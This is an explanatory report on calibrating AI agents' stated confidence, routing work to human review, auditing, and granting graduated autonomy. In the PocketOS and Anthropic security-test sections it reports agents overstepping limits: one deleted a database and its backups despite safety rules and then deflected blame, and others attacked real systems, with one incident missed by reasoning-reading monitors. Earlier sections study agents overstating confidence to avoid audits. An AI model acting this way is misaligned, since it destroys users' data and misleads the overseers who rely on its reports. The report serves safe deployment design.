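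A 10% floor worked much better for Zhang and colleagues than in the firm's example, mainly because truthful reports had a smaller expected error. They averaged three tests of each factor. For a factor that changes the answer 60% of the time, a truthful rating has an expected squared error of 0.08, while a rating of zero has 0.44, or 5.5 times as much. The firm sees only one result per change, so the expected squared error is 0.24 for a truthful report and 0.40 for a report of 100%, or 1.7 times as much. With a 10% floor, reporting 100% makes an audit 4.6 times less likely, which more than offsets the larger error. The firm therefore needs to weight its charges as well as set a floor.

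#### How real models responded

Zhang and colleagues then gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose one that hid the factors if checks depended on the ratings, and a truthful one if checks were independent of them. But the models were prompted to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so this mainly tested whether they could find the largest number in a list.

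When the researchers described the audit rule without listing the rewards, the models adapted far less. They also chose the truthful report much less often, so a weak response to incentives didn't make them honest. But in a game with repeated feedback on their scores, the models hid more factors when checks followed the ratings. Zhang and colleagues treat this result as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size.

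These results suggest that the firm has little reason to expect an agent to work out the routing rule from a description and start gaming it. But training can reward overstatement thousands of times without the model ever reasoning about the rule. None of these three studies trained a model on acceptance, so their prompt experiments can't show that doing so would be safe.

### How much auditing deters overstatement

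The firm could also punish overstatement directly. Suppose an agent gains *V* if an overstated change gets through and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *x*, overstating has an expected payoff of

(1 − *x*) × *V* − *x* × *L*

Honest escalation earns nothing in this example, so overstating doesn't pay if

*x* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*)

If every audit exposes the overstatement, *x* is the chance of an audit. The firm would have to audit at least 10% of accepted changes if the penalty were nine times the gain, and at least half if the penalty equaled the gain.

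*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives a version of this condition that also includes the cost of producing an explanation. It defines the chance of exposure as the chance that an audit takes place and detects the false report. The firm can't use its audit rate as the chance of exposure, because an audit can't show that a prediction of 99% was dishonest if the change turns out to be correct. If a change has a 20% chance of being wrong and the firm audits 10% of accepted changes, the chance of exposure is only 2%, even if auditors catch every error.

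The table shows how large the penalty must be, as a multiple of the gain from acceptance.

| Chance that the change is wrong | Firm audits every accepted change | Firm audits 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 24 |
| 20% | 4 | 49 |
| 5% | 19 | 199 |

To stop an agent from pushing through changes just below a 95% threshold, the firm would need a penalty of about 199 times the gain. If auditors caught only half of the errors, the penalty would need to be about 399 times the gain. Penalties this large would also fall on honest agents. The firm would audit and penalise about three in every thousand changes that had a true 97% chance of being correct. An agent trained with such penalties might learn to escalate nearly everything.

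The condition has little experimental support so far. Bańka and Chudziak had GPT-4.1 play a trader who wanted approval for financial proposals, and another copy play a risk manager who audited 30% of them. When the gain was twice the penalty, the condition required a detection chance of about 67%, so cheating should have been profitable. Yet only 0.4% of approved proposals broke the rules, compared with 0.2% when the penalty was twice the gain. In the main test, the rate stayed below 1% even without audits. Because the trader rarely cheated with or without audits, the low rates are weak evidence that random checks deter deception, although the researchers interpret them that way. The test also assumed that audits were always accurate and that the players never met again.

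The formula is still useful for comparing the firm's options. Halving *V* has about the same effect as doubling *L*, without punishing honest agents for bad luck. If the agent gains nothing from acceptance, the firm doesn't need a penalty.

### Design choices for the firm

The firm should reward correct work equally whether or not it went through review. If a correct change earns one point when the agent escalates it and one point when it skips review, the agent gains nothing by overstating its confidence. The firm should also not judge agents by the share of their changes that skip review, or treat an escalation as a failure. If a separate model makes the predictions, the firm can score that model on accuracy alone.

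The firm should then set a minimum audit rate for all accepted changes, including those with a reported confidence of 100%. In week B, when it accepts 800 changes, a 10% minimum means about 80 audits. At $50 each, these would cost $4,000 a week out of a saving of about $30,000, though thorough audits would cost more. These audits can also supply the random sample the firm needs to estimate its error rate.

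The firm should choose which changes to audit only after recording the agent's predictions, so the agent can't know which predictions will be scored. The floor can be higher for some kinds of work, such as 30% for payment code, as long as it depends on the files involved and not on the agent's confidence. The firm can audit more changes above the floor if something looks suspicious, but it must record each change's total chance of selection so it can weight the scores correctly.

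If the firm trains its own agent, it should not count a change as a success just because it was accepted. An accepted change that nobody has checked may be wrong, and labelling it correct would teach the agent that reporting high confidence leads to success. The firm can train on escalated changes that reviewers have checked and on audited changes, weighting each audited change by one divided by the probability that it would be audited.

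Its reward also has to value correct work. If it valued only accurate confidence, it could encourage the shortcut described earlier, in which an agent avoids any penalty by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) gives methods for constructing rewards that avoid this. As a basic check before training, the firm can calculate the reward for a deliberately wrong change with a stated confidence of zero and make sure that an honest attempt always earns more.

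## Recognising when calibration has failed

Even an agent with no incentive to overstate its confidence can give predictions that the firm can't use. For example, the model may have been updated, or the firm may have graded past work incorrectly. The average prediction often looks normal when this happens, so the firm needs to check for other signs.

### When nearly every prediction is high

A threshold can sort changes only if the agent's predictions for them differ. Some agents state 90% or more for almost everything, a problem called saturation. The firm then has to accept nearly all of the agent's work or nearly none.

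In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model searched the folder with tools, answered each question three times and stated its confidence. In an easier version, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In that version, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 21 were wrong.

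In the harder version, the folder also held irrelevant documents. The table covers the answers that came with a number.

| | Answers at 90% or more | Correct at 90% or more | Correct below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 of 123 | 81% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 of 114 | 80% | 1 of 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 of 123 | 78% | 12 of 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 of 122 | 92% | 21 of 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 of 118 | 89% | 23 of 37 |
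| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 of 123 | 93% | 20 of 47 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate than Qwen3.8-Max (79% against 74%), but its confidence was much less useful for routing. With a threshold of 90%, a firm would accept 22 wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and only 5 from Qwen3.8-Max, though it would need to review 47 of Qwen's answers. Another 14 answers, nine of them from Gemini, came without a confidence figure, and all 14 were wrong. The firm's software should escalate any change that comes without one.

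High numbers alone don't prove saturation. The inflated agent described at the start stated at least 93% for every correct change and still ranked its work perfectly. The firm should look for large groups of identical predictions, which it can count before it knows any results. Once it has results, it can calculate the AUROC among predictions of 90% or more. A value near 0.5 means stricter thresholds won't help.

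An extreme case is the small language model that Apple offers to app developers on its devices. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found that its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% but was slightly worse than guessing at separating correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). They also tried to separate its confident correct answers from its confident wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging words. This achieved an AUROC of only 0.55, so those features would have given a careful reader little help.

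Recalibration would give all of this model's answers roughly the same probability. Agreement among five answers to the same question was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence. When Pandey and colleagues withheld answers whenever the repeated samples disagreed, accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 43% to 83%. The method requires several runs per question and sends more questions to human review.

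Other models may not need repeated runs. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 questions from the same trivia benchmark. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, while agreement with three further answers scored only 0.77 and 0.79. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a firm should check stated confidence before it pays for repeated runs.

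If the agent's confidence scores are saturated, the firm can test repeated runs or a separately trained scorer on past changes. Until one of these methods can rank changes by how likely they are to be wrong, the firm should review either all or none of each kind of change.

### When the model or the task changes

A correction describes how one model's predictions related to its results on one kind of work. If a new model succeeds more often or is less overconfident, the old correction will be wrong.

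Suppose the firm replaces its agent but keeps the example correction, which turns a stated 95% into 80%. For a change where an error would cost $200, the firm expects to lose $40 without a review, so it skips the $50 review. If the new agent is right only 60% of the time when it states 95%, the real expected loss is $80. On 300 such changes a week, the firm would lose $9,000 more than the reviews would have cost. The firm can also review too much. If the new agent is right 97% of the time when it states 90%, the old correction turns the 90% into 68%, and the firm pays $50 for a review to avoid an expected loss of $6.

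Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including refusals.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the benchmark. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave late-October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave a November rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm had removed some questions from the benchmark in October, so the higher rate doesn't show that GPT-6.2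 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

The rate also depends on settings. The 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon was at high reasoning effort, and at medium effort it was 4%. All these figures concern factual answers, not stated probabilities or code, so the firm can't use them to estimate how far its correction will be off. They are still a good reason not to assume that a successor from the same company behaves like its predecessor.

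Rewording the question can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence again in two equivalent ways, one of which asked for the chance of being wrong. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold because of the wording alone. At the same rate, an engineer who reworded the firm's prompt would move 40 to 90 of its 1,000 weekly changes into or out of review.

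The work can also change while the agent stays the same. In the tests by Sánchez, Claude Fable 5's answers at 90% confidence or more were right 95% of the time when the folder held only relevant documents and 89% when it held everything. With 41 questions, that difference could be chance, but a firm that builds a correction on tidy past tasks should expect lower accuracy at the same stated confidence when it applies the correction to messier ones.

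The earliest sign is a sudden shift in the average prediction or in the share of changes above the threshold, which the firm can detect before it knows whether any of the changes were correct. To find out whether the new predictions are better or worse, it has to audit accepted work. If it audits 80 accepted changes a week and expects 5% to be wrong, it should find about four errors. It would find nine or more by chance about once a year, so nine errors in a week are a reason to stop relying on the correction.

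The firm should record the model version, the settings and the exact wording of the prompt with every prediction. Before switching models, it can run the new one on past tasks with known results and fit a new correction for its confidence scores. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the firm should ask for a fixed version or repeat a small set of test tasks every week.

### When the recorded results are wrong

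The firm judges calibration by comparing predictions with results. If it has recorded the results wrongly, it can mistake a well-calibrated agent for an overconfident one, or fail to notice overconfidence.

The table shows an agent that states 90% on average and is really right 80% of the time.

| How the firm grades past changes | Measured success rate | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 80% | 10 points |
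| Tests that miss half of the wrong changes | 90% | none |
| Reviewers who reject a tenth of the correct changes | 72% | 18 points |

Weak tests are the more dangerous problem. With the tests in the second row, the firm would see no need for a correction, and its accepted changes would contain about twice as many errors as it expected. Collecting more results would not help, because each one would have the same flaw.

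Errors in the other direction, where correct answers are marked wrong, are common in published benchmarks and make a model look more overconfident than it is. When Meyer and colleagues reread every answer that automatic grading had marked wrong, they found that the grader had rejected "James Hazell" because the answer key said "Hazell". The key also credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the grader rejected the correct answer, eight. Of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers and one concerned a disputed question.

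Using a model as the grader doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles and labelled 20 as contradicted. The researchers reread those 20 and changed 15 of the labels because the article either supported the claim or didn't settle the matter.

The grader that Sánchez used had similar faults, such as rejecting "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". For one question, the key required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Three of the six models happened to include it and got some credit, while the other three got none, which created a false difference between them. Before regrading, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, compared with about half under a provisional regrading. The accuracy figures in the saturation table come from the original grader, so some of them are probably too low. The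 confidence figures don't depend on grading, so GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions are just as saturated either way.

The firm can look for grading errors by rereading the failed changes that had the highest predicted chance of success. If several of them are correct, the grading is at least partly at fault. The firm should also reread a random sample of recorded successes, because checking failures alone can only raise the measured success rate. Sánchez checked 25 answers that the grader had passed and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-pass rate of up to about 13%. Later bug reports on changes recorded as correct are another sign of weak tests.

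The firm should fix the tests or the grading rules and regrade its past changes before fitting a new correction. If engineers disagree about whether a change was correct, leaving the change out is safer than guessing.

### When success is mistaken for permission

A success prediction estimates whether the work will achieve its aim, not whether the agent is allowed to take the steps it plans. An agent can therefore correctly predict that an action will finish the task while wrongly believing it has permission to take that action.

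In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting the data. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, though PocketOS later recovered the data.

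When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it replied, "you never asked me to delete anything". According to a post by Crane, quoted in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the company had given the agent explicit safety rules, but these did not stop it.

The agent may also have been wrong about what the deletion would do. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, although a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Even if it had understood the consequences better, it would still have lacked permission. If an agent correctly predicts a 97% chance that a deletion will clear an error, a rule with a 95% threshold lets the deletion through even if nobody has authorised it.

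#### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. None of the instructions specified which systems the models could target.

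Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but mistakenly assumed that the company was part of the exercise and that the attack was permitted. It assumed this because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's, and it almost never questioned the assumption. When the researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

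Claude Mythos 5 was more worrying. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of that evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers made the evidence clearer in reruns, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed what it did, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

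In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. The same caution applies when an agent reports 99% confidence that an action is within its instructions.

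The conditions were unusual because the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents therefore show how far a model can go just by continuing to work on its task, without trying to deceive anyone.

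#### Checking permission separately

A calibration chart can't show that an agent completed a task by forbidden means, because the chart still counts the task as a success. The firm can check the logs for actions that the request did not cover, such as edits to unrelated files or attempts to use other accounts. For each change, auditors should record separately whether it works and whether the agent stayed within its instructions.

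Whoever checks permission should see the request and the actions but not the agent's justification. When Anthropic tested monitors that read models' reasoning after the event, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour. For irreversible actions, the firm also needs hard limits that apply regardless of what the agent predicts.

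### When many results share one mistake

An agent's predictions can be right on average and still expose the firm to a large loss. Copies of the same model share the same knowledge and gaps, so they tend to make the same mistake with the same confidence.

Suppose the firm asks 100 copies of its agent to update 100 services, and each correctly predicts a 95% chance of success. If their errors are independent, about five updates will be wrong. But all 100 copies might rely on the same assumption about how a software library handles time zones, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. The table compares the two situations, assuming each error costs $1,000.

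| | Independent errors | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none are wrong | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | practically zero | 5% |
| Average cost | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost in the worst 5% of batches | about $9,000 or more | $100,000 |

The agent is perfectly calibrated in both columns, since 95% of its updates are correct in the long run. The firm would probably not discover the difference from its record. If it ran ten such batches, each with its own shared assumption, there would be a 60% chance that all 1,000 updates were correct. If the firm then treated those updates as independent, it could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.3%, when the true rate was 5%.

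Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes. If the correlation between any two updates' results is 0.1, the 100 updates provide only about as much evidence as nine independent ones. (The formula is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*), where *n* is the number of results and *ρ* is the correlation.)

A model that is asked the same question again often repeats its mistake. In the trivia tests by Meyer and colleagues, all three additional answers agreed with the original one on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Errors also overlap between models from different companies, as they did when the coding agents agreed on wrong predictions. In Sánchez's tests of six models, four or more failed on 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong. The provisional regrading cut that figure to 14%. The models still tended to fail on the same questions, but the size of the overlap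 is uncertain.

The main sign that calibration has failed is a cluster of errors with a common cause. When a reviewer finds one such error, the firm should search all its accepted changes for the same mistake, since other copies may already be in use. The firm can also release a large batch in stages and check a few changes from the first stage. If all 100 updates in a batch have the same fault, a competent check of any one of them can reveal it. When the firm calculates an error rate, it should count batches as well as individual changes.

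#### Errors that build up along a chain

Errors can also accumulate within one task. If a task has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and every step must succeed, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If an agent reported 95% confidence in each of a task's ten steps, a firm with a 95% threshold for each step would let all ten through and get a wrong result 40% of the time. Each step would need about 99.5% confidence for the whole task to have a 95% chance of success.

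The 60% figure assumes that the steps fail independently. Depending on how the failures overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. An agent that notices and repairs half of its own mistakes would have a 97.5% chance of getting each step right and about a 78% chance of getting them all right.

Longer chains can be harder for other reasons too. In the version of Sánchez's test that included irrelevant documents, the six models together correctly answered 97% of the questions that the designer judged to need two linked look-ups, and 57% of those judged to need five. If each look-up had the same independent chance of success, the two-step result would imply about 93% for five steps. The 57% is a rough figure because only seven questions needed five look-ups, but multiplying per-step success rates would clearly have overestimated accuracy here.

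When this failure occurs, individual steps have a high success rate but finished tasks have a much lower one. The firm should therefore ask for a prediction about the whole task and correct it using the results of whole tasks. It can also place a review where a mistake would spread furthest. In the ten-step example, a reviewer who found and repaired every error after step five would raise the chance of overall success from 60% to 77%.

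## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

The escalation threshold applies to one change at a time. The firm also has to decide what its agent may do routinely, such as merging documentation without asking, using the production database or working overnight unattended. A single success prediction is little help in setting these standing permissions, which the firm should base on months of checked results.

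*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do. The organisation decides what to allow based on how much accountability it is willing to take on, so it may closely supervise even a very capable agent. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a setting in the software around the model, which an organisation can adjust for each task, tool and policy.

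A useful permission specifies the work, the tools and a time limit. For example, the agent may edit and merge documentation, using the code editor and the test runner, for three months or until the model changes. The firm's software should check the permission before every action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that the conditions justifying an agent's authority at the start of a task may lapse while the agent is running. An agent might begin work on a test database and later find that its login also opens the live one.

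### A ladder of levels

The firm could use four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Read | Read code, tickets and logs | Write every change | None |
| 1. Propose | Submit changes | Review every change | No forbidden actions in staged tests |
| 2. Merge | Merge changes above the threshold | Review the rest, audit at least 10% of merged changes and approve each release | Enough reviewed changes to set a threshold that meets the error cap |
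| 3. Release | Merge and release changes above the threshold | Review the rest and audit at least 10% afterwards | A low audited error rate on the current model |

The agent should have a separate level of autonomy for each kind of work. It might release documentation by itself while an engineer still reviews every change to the payment system. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes this arrangement for agents in general. In its scheme, an agent moves up a level in a skill only if there is evidence of competence and a human has authorised it on record, while demotion is automatic.

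Published scales of agent autonomy differ in their requirements for agents. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, has five levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it. At the third level, people review only the claims about the work that are unverified or contested, so what they see doesn't depend on the agent's own confidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* describes four levels, from "Intern" to "Principal", and requires an agent to pass tests of security and business value as well as performance.

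#### How many checks a promotion needs

If reviewers catch every error, then under the cost rule skipping review is cheaper when the error rate among accepted changes is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The table combines this threshold with the 3/*n* rule, assuming that a review costs $50 and that one kind of work gets 20 audits a week.

| Cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate | Checks needed if all are clean | Time needed |
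|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | 60 | 3 weeks |
| $5,000 | 1% | 300 | 15 weeks |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | almost 3 years |

Errors usually cost more at level 3 than at level 2 because they reach customers before anyone has looked at the release. If an error costs $1,000 before release and $5,000 after it, the agent needs five times as many clean checks for level 3 as for level 2.

Only checks on the current model, prompt and tools should count. If the firm changes its model every six months, it can collect 520 checks on each version. Even if all 520 were clean, they would only support a claim that the error rate is no higher than about 0.6%, which is low enough only for work where an error costs less than about $8,700. The agent would also qualify for this permission just as the firm replaced the model. For more expensive errors, the firm has to pay for more checks, make the errors cheaper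 to undo, or keep a person in the process.

The firm should also require a minimum period, such as four weeks, and checks from several projects, since results within one project aren't independent. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents that repair computer networks, similarly requires an agent to stay above every performance threshold for a minimum period before promotion.

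### What should cause demotion

Some events should lower the agent's level at once, before anyone has worked out the cause.

| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The agent takes an action outside its instructions | Level 0 for all work |
| The firm or its supplier changes the model, prompt or tools | Level 1 for all work |
| Predictions shift suddenly or go missing | Level 1 for the affected work |
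| An audit finds a severe error | Level 1 for that kind of work |
| Audits find two or more ordinary errors in a week | Level 1 for that kind of work |

Demotion should be faster than promotion because a late demotion costs more than unnecessary review. Suppose the agent merges 100 interface changes a week without review, and each error costs $1,000. Keeping the agent at level 1 for a week longer than needed costs the firm at most $5,000 in reviews. If the error rate has risen to 30% and the agent keeps its level, that week's errors cost $30,000.

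An overly sensitive rule would keep the agent at level 1 much of the time. With ten audits a week and a normal error rate of 3%, at least one audit finds an error in about a quarter of weeks, but two or more find errors in only about two weeks a year. If the error rate rose to 30%, a rule that requires two errors in a week would still catch the problem within a week 85% of the time.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* also describes a system that automatically demotes an agent for a single category of incident when its failure rate in that category passes a limit. The system tracks how often people override the agent, and a pattern of overrides triggers a review. The firm could do the same at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, people look at most of the work only after its release, so the firm would see few overrides and would have to rely on audits.

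### AWS's trust score

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a complete scheme of this kind. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list only |
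| T2 | 41–70 | Write, with human approval of high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4 | 91–100 | Full access, with audits afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must hold a score five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window. The gap stops an agent near a boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score drops below a separate minimum, whatever its total score.

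Several parts of the design would suit the firm. Software outside the agent enforces the permissions and hides tools that the agent's tier doesn't allow. If one agent delegates to another, the action gets the lower of their two tiers, so an agent can't gain access by delegating to a more trusted one. The system compares stated confidence with past accuracy and doubles the penalty for overconfident failures. Any change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers new tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release.

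The weakness is that one score covers all of an agent's work. Suppose 45 of an agent's last 50 actions were documentation edits, all correct, and five were database changes, of which only one was correct. Its accuracy is 46 out of 50, or 92%. If its other four scores are 98, its total is

0.25 × 92 + 0.75 × 98 = 96.5

That is above the 96 it needs to enter T4, so the agent gets full access, including to the databases where it fails four times out of five. The separate safety minimum might not help, because the scheme defines safety as respecting boundaries and using permitted tools, and an agent can damage a database with a tool it is allowed to use.

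Accuracy also has too little weight to limit an agent's autonomy. If only the weights applied, an agent with perfect scores on everything else would stay in T4 even if 17 of its last 50 actions were wrong.

The 50-action window is also short. Fifty actions without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 6%. If a review costs $50, that record justifies skipping it only when an error would cost less than about $830, and T4 has no such limit. The weights and tier boundaries are adjustable, so the firm could keep a separate accuracy record for each kind of work and require a minimum for each, as AWS does for safety. This would require more data, because if one action in ten is a database change, the agent has to take about 500 actions to fill a 50-action window for databases.

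### Limits that no prediction should lift

Even an agent at the highest level should hand some actions to a person. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, combines the confidence threshold with two other conditions:

escalate if the predicted success is below the threshold, **or** the action is irreversible, **or** its cost exceeds the agent's budget

Any one of the conditions is enough to require escalation, and a high prediction rules out only the first. An agent that is 99.9% sure still has to escalate an irreversible action. The firm should add a fourth condition, that the action falls outside the agent's remit.

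The threshold isn't enough when the possible loss is large. Suppose an agent gives a data migration a 99% chance of success, and failure would cost $1 million. Going ahead without review has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, which is 200 times the cost of a $50 review. A reviewer who caught just one error in ten would save $1,000 on average.

Under the cost rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju analysed, the confidence threshold for this action would be 1 − 50/1,000,000, or 99.995%. The firm would need about 60,000 checks without an error to show that the agent was that reliable, and an agent could pass the threshold simply by stating 100%. Because the firm can't measure such small risks, it needs a limit that applies regardless of the agent's stated confidence.

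#### Irreversible actions

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on what the tool does and how hard the action is to undo in practice. A manager's approval doesn't make a deletion easier to reverse. The firm can often make the action easier to reverse, for example by having its software copy a table before the agent deletes it. The copy must be stored where the agent can't reach it, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database.

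Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if each of the firm's 1,000 weekly changes took 50 actions and the same share were irreversible, people would have to approve 400 irreversible actions a week, enough to cause approval fatigue. Making more actions reversible would therefore reduce that fatigue as well as protect the data.

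*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order of checks that limits how many requests reach a human reviewer. Software first blocks actions that are never allowed, then approves those on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Overly broad categories cause it to stop harmless actions, and overly narrow ones are a burden to maintain.

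#### Spending and remit

A spending limit should cover the total as well as each purchase. Otherwise, an agent with a cap of $500 per purchase could spend $49,900 on 100 purchases of $499 each, without breaking the rule or intending to get round it. A firm could add a daily cap for each agent and a combined daily cap for all its agents that is lower than the sum of their individual caps.

An agent should make only the decisions the firm has given it. An agent asked to retry failed card payments might correctly predict that refunding the customers would end the complaints, but someone else decides on refunds. The firm can enforce many of these limits by restricting the agent's files, accounts and tools. Where software can't enforce a limit, the firm should tell the agent to ask.

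### How people grant autonomy in practice

Individual users already grant their agents more autonomy informally as they gain experience. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions from late 2025 to early 2026, when the tool asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%.

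Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

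The study measured how much autonomy people granted, not whether the agent's performance justified it. Anthropic found that, among its own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and nobody compared users' approval settings with an audited error rate. The firm shouldn't treat growing familiarity with an agent as a reason to give it more autonomy.

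Watching an agent and interrupting it also has limits. This works if someone is present and the agent's mistakes develop slowly, but nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

#### When Claude stops to ask

Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

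An agent that asks more questions on hard tasks shows some discrimination, because it fails hard tasks more often, but the discrimination could still be very slight. Suppose an agent would fail 40 of 100 hard tasks and 10 of 100 easy ones, and it asks a question on 20 of the hard tasks and 10 of the easy ones.

| | Questions at random within each group | Questions only before failures |
|---|---|---|
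| Questions on hard and easy tasks | 20 and 10 | 20 and 10 |
| Failures preceded by a question | 9 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| AUROC of asking as a warning | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Both agents ask twice as often on hard tasks, so Anthropic's measure can't tell them apart. The first is barely better than guessing.

Claude's reasons for stopping also suggest that many of its questions weren't warnings. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13% of cases, and to get approval before acting in 11%.

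The firm can test its own agent on past tasks with known answers. It would record when the agent asks a question, tell the agent to continue without a reply, and compare the failure rates of tasks with and without a question. If the rates are similar, the questions may still be useful, but the firm shouldn't rely on them to prevent failures.

### What the law requires

The European Union requires human involvement in some uses of AI, no matter how confident or accurate the system is. According to Roitman, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make it possible for a person to understand, monitor and override the systems' outputs. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic advises governments against such a requirement because it would create friction without necessarily improving safety.

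Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product safety law. Systems already in use before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

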